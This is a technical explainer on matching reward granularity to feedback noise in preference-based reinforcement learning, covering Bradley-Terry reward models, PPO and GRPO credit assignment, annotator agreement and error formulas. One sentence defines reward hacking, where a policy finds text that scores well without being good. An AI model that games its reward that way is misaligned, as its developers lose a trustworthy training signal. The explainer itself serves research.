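# Matching Reward Granularity to Feedback Noise in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

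## How a preference becomes a reward for each part of an answer

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer system on judgements of which of two behaviours is better. It suits tasks whose goal people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a convincing backflip. It usually has three stages. First, people, or other models standing in for them, compare pairs of behaviours. Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any behaviour a numerical score. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system, called the policy, to earn higher scores.

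*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this approach up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and took three to five seconds on average to pick the better one. Between 30 minutes and 5 hours of this work was enough for most tasks. Language model developers later adopted the approach as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

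A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training raises or lowers the probability of individual tokens. The judge usually sees only the finished answer, so some procedure has to turn a verdict on the whole answer into a training signal for each part. Reward granularity, or level, is the size of the unit that receives its own reward or credit. Feedback noise is the difference between the feedback received and the true quality of what the judge evaluated, and it includes both random errors and systematic bias.

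A short example will serve throughout. Someone asks a language model why the Earth has seasons, and the model answers in six sentences:

1. The Earth's axis leans about 23 degrees from upright.
2. In July the northern half of the planet leans toward the Sun.
3. Sunlight then reaches it at a steeper angle and for more hours a day.
4. The Earth is closest to the Sun in July.
5. In January the northern half leans away, so its days are short and cold.
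6. South of the equator the seasons run the other way round.

The fourth sentence is false, since the Earth comes closest to the Sun in early January. The other five are true. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the answer has 90 tokens, 15 per sentence. A rival answer is identical except that its fourth sentence has "farthest" instead of "closest". A judge compares the two and prefers the rival.

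### From a comparison to a score

The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a score $r$ and makes the probability of preferring one item depend on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so a score of 0.8 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

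The formula already accounts for the noise that arises when judges disagree about two nearly equal answers. But it also implies that judges almost never err when the gap is wide, and people err more often than that. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, so even when one answer is far better, the pair gets the right label only 95% of the time.

To build a reward model for text, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the last token and outputs one number. They train it to make the observed choices probable, by minimising

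$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The derivative of this loss shows how hard each pair pulls on the scores. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points exerts a pull of about 0.05. If the judge mislabelled that same pair, the pull is about 0.95 in the wrong direction, so confident mistakes in the labels weigh heavily.

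For the seasons answers, the comparison gives one bit of information about 180 tokens and does not single out the fourth sentence. A reward model can learn that false astronomy lowers a score only from many other pairs in which such errors distinguish the losing answer from the winning one.

A more detailed rating scale would not change this. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats two kinds of resolution as separate dimensions of feedback. One is temporal, meaning that a judgement may concern a single action, a segment, an episode or the system's behaviour as a whole. The other is the number of values the judge can choose from, which ranges from two to a continuous scale. A mark of 2 out of 5 for the seasons answer is temporally coarse but uses a fairly fine scale, while a thumbs-down on the word "closest" is temporally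 fine but allows only two values. Lambert reports that developers most often reduce graded ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". The Llama 2 team added a term for the size of the gap between ratings, but the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing gains.

### The levels, from token to trajectory

The token is the smallest unit in common use for text. A segment is a run of consecutive tokens, or consecutive actions in robotics, that shares one reward. A sentence is a segment with a natural boundary. A step is one stage in a chain of reasoning, such as a line of a derivation. In a conversation or a task involving tools, a turn is one complete contribution by the model before the user or the environment replies. The whole response is the largest unit for a single answer. In control and in tasks with many turns, the largest unit is the trajectory, which is everything the system did from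 start to finish.

How much these distinctions matter depends on how much behaviour a single score covers, which varies widely by task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (deciding how much each part of a behaviour contributed to its result), gives typical lengths. A model's solution to a grade-school mathematics problem runs to about 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem runs to 10,000 to 30,000 or more. An agent that browses or writes software may take from 10 to over 100 turns and often produces or reads more than 100,000 tokens.

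### From a score to an update

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a series of actions, each taken in some state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that the reward is typically zero at every token before the end.

The policy does not simply maximise the reward model's score. The usual objective also contains a penalty:

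$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation, and an unconstrained policy may find text that scores well without being good, which is called reward hacking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, applies the penalty at every token for this reason. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to optimise the same objective, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves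 and needs no separate reward model.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) shows how the score and the penalty combine into a reward for each token of an answer with $T$ tokens:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary RLHF thus applies a separate penalty to each token but scores the answer's quality only once, at the last token. In the seasons answer, that token is in the sixth sentence, which makes a true claim.

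The next stage moves this reward to the tokens that earned it. The update follows the policy gradient, which changes the model's parameters in proportion to

$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more probable. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better that token turned out than expected. The update makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage scales the change. The two dominant algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate $A_t$.

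Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value function or critic, to predict from any point in the answer how much reward is still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for the prediction just before token $t$. The surprise at that token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the advantage adds up the surprises from that token onward, giving later ones less weight:

$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

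For language models, $\gamma$ is commonly 1. $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, determines how far back a surprise affects the advantages of earlier tokens. Suppose, leaving the KL penalty aside, that an answer scores 1 if all of it is true and 0 if any of it is false. A good critic might predict 0.9 until the word "closest", then 0.4, because the model could still write "January", and 0 after "July". With $\lambda = 0$, "closest" receives an advantage of −0.5, "July" receives −0.4, and every other token receives 0. With $\lambda = 1$, each token of the three true sentences before the error receives −0.9. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 penalizes only the words that led to the error, but it relies entirely on the critic's predictions, and Zhang calls an accurate critic for sequences of thousands of tokens notoriously difficult to train.

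PPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction given by the sign of the advantage, the token stops contributing to the update.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group:

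$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's own score, $\bar r$ is the average score in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

If three sampled answers about the seasons score 1 and the one with the false sentence scores 0, GRPO gives each of the three an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73. *VeriGate* (2026) observes that every step of an answer has the same advantage, even though GRPO computes and limits the probability ratios token by token. All 90 tokens of the flawed answer get −1.73, including the 75 in true sentences.

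### Judged, rewarded and credited units

"Token-level" can describe the unit a judge evaluates, the unit that receives a reward, or the unit that receives its own advantage. These units often differ within one system.

| System | Unit judged | Unit rewarded | Unit with its own advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clip of one or two seconds | Single time step | Single time step |
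| RLHF with PPO | Whole response | Whole response, plus a KL penalty per token | Token |
| GRPO with one score per answer | Whole response | Whole response | Whole response, copied to every token |
| Fine-grained RLHF | Part-sentence, sentence and whole response | The same three units | Token |

The gap between the unit people judge and the unit that receives a reward is largest in the robotics case. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips but trained a network to score single time steps, and they put the sum of each clip's scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses the same construction nine years later and labels ties 0.5. Each comparison constrains only the two sums, so moving reward from one moment of a clip to another doesn't change the fit to that comparison. How the network divides reward within a clip therefore depends on what it learns from other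 clips containing similar moments.

The last row of the table is the method from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Annotators marked which part of an answer contained which kind of error. Separate reward models then scored the parts, and the training code placed each score on the last token of its part. PPO was otherwise unchanged, so the rewards became finer while the advantages stayed at the token level. Process reward models also make the reward finer, by scoring each step of a solution. Lambert points out that the term "outcome reward model" can mislead, because such a model typically outputs a prediction at every token, even though its training label is a single verdict on the final answer, copied to every token.

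### What each level would convey about the false sentence

With a response-level reward, the learner receives one low score for the seasons answer. Under PPO, the critic's predictions affect how much each token is penalized. If the critic keeps predicting a score of 1 to the end despite the false fourth sentence, and $\lambda = 0.95$, the entire prediction error occurs at token 90. The true sixth sentence then receives advantages between −0.49 and −1, while the false fourth sentence receives advantages between −0.10 and −0.21 because it is further from the end.

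A sentence-level reward might give +0.5 to each true sentence and −0.5 to the false one, the values Wu and colleagues use in an illustration of factual scoring. The surprise now comes at token 60, the end of the fourth sentence. To produce it, the critic only has to predict that each sentence will be true, which takes no knowledge of astronomy. With the same $\lambda$, the false sentence receives between −0.49 and −1, and the end of the first sentence receives only −0.10. The fifth and sixth sentences receive nothing because their rewards match the critic's predictions. The true second and third sentences still receive some of the penalty because PPO passes a surprise backward without regard to sentence boundaries.

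A token-level reward could put the penalty on the exact word at fault, and $\lambda$ would matter much less, but someone must first decide which word that is. Changing "closest" to "farthest" makes the fourth sentence true, and so does changing "July" to "January". Two careful annotators could therefore mark different words, and the answer doesn't show which of them is right.

Finer rewards also require more judgements, six or ninety instead of one, and each can be wrong. A fact-checking model that mistakes the sixth sentence for an error would apply a strong penalty directly to a true statement about the southern hemisphere. A response-level score avoids that mistake, but a low score also penalizes the correct sentences in the response. Anyone choosing a level therefore has to work out when a finer reward helps, given imperfect feedback.

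## Where feedback noise comes from and how it varies with what is judged

Suppose ten people check the fourth sentence of the seasons answer, which puts the Earth closest to the Sun in July. One knows the sentence is wrong but approves it by clicking the wrong button. Several others approve it because they think summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. Asking more people reduces the effect of the one misclick on the average, but the misconception continues to skew the average as long as the same share of people hold it.

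More generally, let $n$ judgements of the same thing share a bias $b$, and let each add its own independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, one judgement has an expected squared error of 0.34. Averaging ten judgements reduces it to 0.115, but it stays above 0.09 however many are averaged. Whether an error counts as bias depends on whose judgements are averaged. A strict annotator's severity is a constant bias if that person labels everything, but in a large pool lenient annotators offset it, so it behaves like random error.

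### Errors that people make

People who compare the same two answers often choose differently. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four annotators compared the same 100 pairs of long answers to difficult questions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One answer is rarely better than another in every respect, so an annotator who values brevity and one who values completeness can disagree and both be right by their own standards. A single reward has to average their preferences, so the difference between them acts as noise in training.

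One person can also judge the same thing differently on different occasions. Metz and colleagues list knowledge and exhaustion among the states that shape a person's feedback. Researchers often model such slips with a fixed lapse rate, like the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) added a lapse rate when they fitted 1,812 human preferences between short clips from a grid-world delivery game, but it did not improve the predictions.

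Changing the assumption about what people judge did improve predictions of their preferences. The standard formula assumes that people add up the rewards inside each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far the actions in the clip fell short of the best ones available. In their example, one car speeds towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward, but most viewers would probably prefer the second. On the human data, the prediction loss was 0.573 for the regret model and 0.620 for the summing model, compared with 0.693 for random guessing.

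If people judge by regret but the reward model assumes they judge by summed reward, some consistent choices look like noise. This mismatch is a systematic error, so collecting more choices doesn't help.

### Errors from models and from sampling

A reward model inherits the errors in its labels and adds its own, and these get worse when developers use it on units it never saw in training. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) tested this by taking a reward model trained on complete answers, scoring each answer at the start and end of every sentence, and using the difference as that sentence's reward. An AI judge preferred a policy trained with a purpose-built sentence-level reward model over the policy trained on these differences 76.5% of the time, but over one trained with ordinary response-level rewards only 58.5% of the time.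 With a correction for answer length, the figures were 59.5% and 51.4%. The paper attributes the poor result from score differences to errors in scoring unfinished text. Rewards can therefore become less useful when developers make them finer without retraining the model that produces them.

An AI judge can easily assess the same item many times, but repetition does not remove all of its errors. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), an AI judge voted eight times on each proof, and a proof passed only if all eight votes found no error. Human checkers rejected 8.7% of the proofs that passed and accepted 18.1% of those that failed. Combined with the share of proofs that passed, these figures imply that about 7% of all the proofs humans would reject had passed. If the votes had erred independently and each had missed a flaw half the time, only 1 in 256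 flawed proofs would have passed. The number of favourable votes was still informative, as humans found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs with eight favourable votes and in 30.2% of those with seven.

Consistency within one setting can hide errors too. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites a kappa of only about 0.3 for the consistency of AI judges across languages. A developer who repeats the test only in English would miss this inconsistency.

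Some methods estimate the value of a step without human labels, by having the policy finish the solution several times from that point and taking the share of final answers that are correct. If the true chance of success is $p$, an estimate from $n$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The credit for a step is the difference between the estimates before and after it, so it contains the errors of both.

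If a bad step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 50%, and that chance is estimated from eight continuations on each side of the step, the estimate falls only 56% of the time. It stays the same 18% of the time and rises 25% of the time, and a rise would reward the bad step. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 5 percentage points takes 196 continuations on each side. Smaller steps need more precise estimates because they usually change the chance of success by less.

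Sampling more continuations does not remove the error of treating a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) covers 237 reasoning traces, most of them annotated by physicists. Of the 154 traces with a correct final answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, and checking only the final answer would count those 24 as successes.

### Agreement on whole responses, steps and spans

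The best evidence on how reliability changes with the unit being judged comes from annotators who judged the same material at several levels. In a pilot of 18 traces for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, annotators judged the final answer, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and identified the first wrong step. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators choose between whole answers and highlight the spans they liked or disliked.

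Two other studies measured agreement on spans alone, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) for errors in translations and *Real-World Summarization* (2025) for errors in generated summaries. Both use the F1 score, which is 0 if two sets of marks have nothing in common and 1 if they match completely.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% |
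| | Whether the reasoning contains an error | 85.9% |
| | First wrong step, within one step | 64.3% |
| | First wrong step, exactly | 43.4% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Which whole answer is better | Kappa 0.47 |
| | Exact spans and the reasons for marking them | Negligible |
| *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* | Error spans in translations | F1 at most 0.51 |
| *Real-World Summarization* | Error spans in summaries, any overlap | F1 0.34 |
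| | Overlapping spans with the same error type | F1 0.20 |

Agreement falls as the unit gets smaller, partly because chance agreement falls too. Two people who guess at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a tenth of the time when picking one of ten steps. If we assume those chance levels for the physics traces, the 85.9% agreement on the yes-or-no question corresponds to a kappa of about 0.72, and the 43.4% agreement on the step to about 0.37. The gap narrows but remains large. With only 18 traces, the exact figures are uncertain.

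Allowing an error of one step raised agreement about steps from 43% to 64%, so many of the disagreements were off by only one step. Grouping neighbouring steps into one unit would remove some of these disagreements, just as marking whole sentences removes the need to choose between "closest" and "July" in the seasons answer.

Low agreement on spans can come from omissions as well as opposing views. CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask annotators to mark every good and bad passage, so one person might leave out a mark that they would endorse if shown it. They therefore treat the variation as information about the range of human preferences. That is reasonable for their method, which rewrites only the passages an annotator disliked. But in a token-level reward that treats every unmarked word as acceptable, each omission becomes a wrong label.

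Rare errors are harder to locate than common ones. In the translation study, agreement was much lower for infrequent categories, and for several of them, such as currency formats, no language model matched a single human mark. An average over all errors can therefore hide where a fine-grained reward is least reliable. On most measures, people agreed with each other more closely than models agreed with people. Two of the exceptions were mistranslations, where GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as people, and grammar, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found moderate agreement between language models and people overall, and models sometimes reached the level of agreement among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test.

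Some step-level labels look much more reliable. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), three people classified errors in solutions to logic puzzles, and each pair agreed 89% to 93% of the time. These are raw percentages, which are high whenever one label is much more common than the others. The annotators also followed detailed rules, including one to mark an error when in doubt. Such a rule makes people more consistent, but it can also make all of them too strict.

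Benchmarks can also make feedback look less noisy than it is. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, assigned three experts to each solution and added up to two more if they disagreed. Harder problems usually needed more experts, and solutions that five experts could not resolve were discarded. This produces clean test labels, but a reward model in training also has to score such cases.

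A narrower question can make judges more reliable even when they are still judging a whole answer. Shan and Shao point to evidence that yes-or-no checklists improve evaluators' reliability. For example, "Does this answer give the correct month?" is easier to answer consistently than "How good is this answer?"

Results for reward models are mixed. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) collected scores for every sentence of general-purpose answers and trained a process reward model on them. It found step-level supervision significantly less accurate than response-level supervision on general tasks, especially long ones such as writing articles. The 2025 sentence-level reward model, however, was 2.7% more accurate on average than its response-level counterpart on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two answers. It was trained on preferences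 between whole answers and learned how much each sentence should count, so the result shows that dividing an answer into sentences can help a model judge the whole, but not that the score of each sentence is correct.

### Why large variance is not the same as noise

Li and colleagues also argue that token rewards are noisy because their variance is often one to two orders of magnitude higher than that of response-level signals. They support this with plots of example rewards but give no table of measured variances.

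Variance describes how much rewards differ from one another, whereas noise is how far they are from the truth. A perfect token-level reward for the seasons answer might give −1 to "closest" and 0 to the other 89 tokens. It has a variance of about 0.011 and no noise. Spreading the same penalty evenly gives every token −1/90, so the variance is zero, yet all 90 rewards are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the two quantities are linked by

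$$\text{Var}(\text{reward}) = \text{Var}(\text{true value}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})$$

A plot of the rewards shows only the left side. Separating the terms on the right takes trusted labels or repeated independent judgements.

Some of the variance Li and colleagues observed is probably error. They define a token's reward as the logarithm of its probability under an ideal policy, so an unusual but accurate word can receive a low score. They also report that small differences in style between the reward model and the policy can make token scores fluctuate sharply. A bias against an unfamiliar style is systematic, so scoring the same text again with the same model would reproduce it. But Li and colleagues treat token-level error as purely random in their error formula, which weighs the noise of fine rewards against the imprecision of coarse ones.

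### Clip length and number of grades in control tasks

In control tasks, researchers can change the unit of judgement by making clips longer or shorter. Knox and colleagues compared clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 moves on 30 randomly generated grid tasks (100 according to their figure captions). For each length, they generated clips of random actions and had a computer label pairs of them using the true reward. They learned a reward function from 3 to 3,000 labels and checked whether the best policy under it was close to the best policy under the true reward.

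Knox and colleagues generated the labels in two ways. Noise-free labels always favoured the better clip. Random labels followed the probabilities of the preference formula, so close pairs often received the wrong label. They tested both kinds of label with clips judged by total reward and with clips judged by regret. They summarised the results with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance always rises with clip length and 0 if there is no relation.

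| How the computer judged clips | Noise-free labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Regret | 0.25, not significant | 0.47, very small effect |

Longer clips helped most when the labels reflected total reward. One label on a 20-move clip covers more of the task than a label on a single move. If each move loses 1 point, comparing single moves shows that reaching the goal is better than making another move, but not how many moves the goal is worth. Longer clips combine losses and gains, so comparing them gives evidence about that too. But a preference between two 20-move clips does not show which moves led to the preference. Knox and colleagues expected this trade-off, and in these small tasks the extra information outweighed the difficulty of assigning credit to individual moves.

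Random labels weakened the effect of length when clips were judged by total reward, probably because random choices also show how large a difference is. If one clip wins 73% of the time, the formula implies a gap of 1 point, while a noise-free label shows only which clip is better. Knox and colleagues prove that labels based on total reward can fail to identify the right reward function when they contain no noise, and also when clips are a single move long. Regret already accounts for the position in which a clip ends, which may explain why length mattered less when clips were judged by regret.

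The simulated noise differs from human error in how it varies with clip length. Longer clips tend to differ more in total reward, and the formula produces fewer mistakes as that difference grows. A person, however, may forget how a longer clip began. The experiment therefore measures how much can be learned from longer clips but leaves out the added difficulty of judging them.

The number of grades is a separate choice, which Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, LiRE, sorts 25-step robot clips into a ranked list. Each comparison has three possible results: better, worse or tied. A tie threshold sets how far apart two clips' scores must be before one counts as better, so a lower threshold produces more distinct ranks. The default threshold was 12.5 points out of a possible 250. Lower thresholds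 improved performance. At a threshold of 25, LiRE did about as well on one button-pressing task as a baseline that did not use ranked lists.

A computer derived these labels from the true reward, so they contained no errors. The experiment therefore shows that finer grades help when every grade is correct. In a separate test, Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels, and LiRE lost less performance than the baseline. But they did not vary the threshold and the error rate together. Human judges would probably make most of their mistakes on the close pairs that a low threshold adds.

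Evidence from human classification suggests that a few extra categories do little to reduce agreement. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), researchers classified users' messages by the feedback they contained. Agreement (kappa) was 0.70 with two categories and 0.74 with three, but fell to 0.60 with a more detailed scheme.

### Measurements to make before choosing a level

A developer can estimate random error by collecting repeat labels. Some annotators see the same items again after a delay, and other people label those items independently. If two yes-or-no labels err independently at the same rate $e$, they agree with probability

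$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 93% then implies an error rate of about 3.6% per label, and agreement of 86% implies about 7.6%. These figures exclude errors that both annotators share, so the developer also needs a smaller set of items with trusted answers. Comparing chance-corrected agreement on whole answers, sentences and spans from the same responses shows how much reliability falls at each finer level.

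The reward model needs a separate accuracy test at each level. High accuracy in choosing between whole answers does not guarantee accuracy at finer levels, as the 2025 sentence-level reward model illustrates. Developers can test both using pairs of answers that differ in one known place. With the two seasons answers, they can check whether the reward model scores the version with "farthest" higher, and then whether its sentence scores differ mainly at the fourth sentence.

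It also matters whether errors within one response move together. With trusted labels for every sentence, a developer can subtract them from the model's scores and compute the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of sentences in the same response. For $n$ sentences with equally variable errors, averaging the scores is worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judgements. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the six sentence scores of the seasons answer are worth about 1.7. An AI judge that dislikes the answer's style, for instance, might mark down all six sentences at once. That would distort the score of the whole answer, but if the penalty is the same for every sentence, the false sentence still receives the lowest score.

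## The trade-off between averaging and noise

When several tokens share one reward, some of their random errors cancel, but real differences in their quality disappear too. Li and colleagues combine the two effects in one formula. They divide a response into $K$ segments. If $r_t$ is the true reward of token $t$, and $r_k$ is the reward that all tokens in segment $S_k$ share, the total error is

$$\text{err} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t\in S_k}(r_t-r_k)^2 + c^2K$$

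The double sum is the averaging error, which measures how far the shared rewards are from each token's true reward. If $r_k$ is the mean of the segment's true rewards, splitting a segment never increases this error, because each part gets a mean that fits its own tokens at least as well. The term $c^2K$ is the noise, where $c^2$ is the variance of the random error in one token's reward. Each segment adds $c^2$, so the noise rises with $K$. An extra boundary is worthwhile if it lowers the averaging error by more than $c^2$.

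Consider a response of 300 tokens that starts badly and improves steadily, so that the true reward rises evenly from −1 to 1. If we cut it into $K$ equal segments, the true rewards in each segment cover a range of $2/K$. Values spread evenly over a range of width $w$ have a variance of $w^2/12$, which here is $1/(3K^2)$. Adding this up over 300 tokens gives

$$\text{err} \approx \frac{100}{K^2} + c^2K$$

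| Segments | Averaging error | Total error, $c^2 = 1$ | Total error, $c^2 = 25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 125 |
| 2 | 25 | 27 | 75 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 14.1 | 86.1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 152.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 251 |
| 300 | 0 | 300 | 7,500 |

The error is lowest near $K = (200/c^2)^{1/3}$, which gives 6 segments for $c^2 = 1$ and 2 for $c^2 = 25$. Because of the cube root, the best number of segments halves only when the noise variance rises eightfold, so a rough estimate of the noise is good enough in this example. If a developer believes $c^2$ is 2 or 0.5 when it is really 1, the formula gives 5 or 7 segments, and the error is only about 3% above the minimum.

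### When a shared reward reduces noise

Li and colleagues do not state when the noise equals $c^2K$, but we can derive one case. Suppose every token has its own noisy reward, the errors are independent with variance $c^2$, and a segment's reward is the mean of its tokens' rewards. For a segment of $L$ tokens, the mean has error variance $c^2/L$. All $L$ tokens receive that error, so the segment contributes $L \times c^2/L = c^2$, and $K$ segments contribute $c^2K$.

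Li and colleagues also allow $r_k$ to be the reward of the segment's last token. Token errors then don't average out, because all $L$ tokens receive the last token's error, which has variance $c^2$. The noise summed over a response of $N$ tokens is therefore $Nc^2$ for any number of segments. The averaging error in the 300-token example also quadruples, to $400/K^2$, because the last token's reward is at one end of its segment's range.

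The noise is also $Nc^2$ if a judge reads each segment, gives it one fresh score for average quality, and is equally unreliable at every length. With $c^2 = 1$, the total error in the example is 400 for one segment, 302.8 for six, and 300 for single tokens. Coarser units save the judge work but do not make the rewards more accurate.

Real judges are probably less reliable on shorter segments, since annotators agree less as the unit gets smaller. Suppose the error variance of one judgement is $c^2/\sqrt{L}$ for a segment of length $L$, which falls with length more slowly than it would if independent errors were averaged. With $K$ segments, the total error becomes $100/K^2 + 17.3c^2\sqrt{K}$, and the best number of segments is 4 when $c^2 = 1$. Developers therefore need to know how quickly the error shrinks as segments get longer, as well as how large it is at one length.

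With a fixed budget, the original formula holds even if a single judgement is equally noisy at every length. If a developer divides 300 independent judgements equally among $K$ segments, each segment's reward is the average of $300/K$ judgements and has an error variance of $c^2K/300$. Summed over 300 tokens, the variance is $c^2K$. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for language model agents. They estimate rewards from sampled continuations, and these estimates are noisy when there are few continuations per step. They therefore also reward groups of actions, which divides the same number of continuations among fewer units.

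Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ForkGRPO*, prove a related result for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions. Their method credits a segment with the change in average final reward across it, estimated from $M$ continuations at each boundary. The theorem compares this with giving every segment the same advantage:

- A shared advantage has an average squared error of at least $H$, the expected variance of the true changes across the segments of an answer. Sampling more complete answers cannot reduce $H$.
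- The segment estimates have an average squared error of at most $2\nu^2/M$, where $\nu^2$ is a quarter of the squared range of the reward.

Segment credit is therefore more accurate whenever $M > 2\nu^2/H$. In the mathematics experiments, the reward is −1 or 1 and $M$ is 8, so the bound on the error is 0.25. The theorem guarantees an improvement only if $H$ exceeds 0.25, meaning that the segments' effects on the chance of success have a standard deviation of more than 25 percentage points. This condition is hard to meet, but the bound describes the worst case. When success is nearly certain or nearly impossible, the estimates are much less noisy, and segment credit can be more accurate even with smaller differences between segments.

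Short segments usually have smaller effects but the same bound on their noise. To limit the influence of that noise, Jia and colleagues shrink uncertain credit by multiplying each estimated change $\Delta$ by roughly $\Delta^2/(\Delta^2+u)$, where $u$ is the bound on its squared error. With $u = 0.25$, an estimated change of 0.25 shrinks to 0.05, while a change of 1 shrinks only to 0.8. They acknowledge that small but real effects lose most of their credit as a result.

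Coarse credit also does more harm when the available actions differ more in value. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this result to mix two levels of credit.

### Errors that tokens share

So far the token errors have been independent. Now let any two token errors in a response have correlation $\rho$, as when a reward model dislikes the style of the whole answer. The mean over a segment of $L$ tokens then has an error variance of $c^2[1+(L-1)\rho]/L$. Multiplying by $L$ and adding up the segments gives a noise term of

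$$c^2\big[K(1-\rho) + N\rho\big]$$

The term $c^2N\rho$ does not depend on $K$, so coarser rewards cannot remove it. In the 300-token example with $c^2 = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this term is 30. Six segments are still the best choice, but the total error is 38.2 instead of 8.8. With $\rho = 0.5$, the total rises to about 155, and the best number of segments is 7. The best segments are slightly shorter even though the rewards are much worse, because merging tokens now removes less noise.

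If $\rho$ is positive, this model is equivalent to adding the same random shift to every token's reward in an answer, plus a separate random error for each token. The shift does not change the ranking of sentences within an answer, but it distorts GRPO's comparisons between answers.

Sometimes only neighbouring tokens share an error, for instance when a reward model misreads a phrase. Suppose the 300 tokens fall into 30 runs of 10, and all tokens in a run have the same error. If every segment consists of whole runs, the noise is $10c^2K$, and with $c^2 = 1$ the best number of segments falls from 6 to 3. Local correlation therefore favours coarser rewards, unlike a shift of the whole response, which favours finer ones. The average correlation between two tokens in this example is only 0.03, so a developer who measured just the average would miss the problem. Plotting the correlation against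 the distance between tokens is better.

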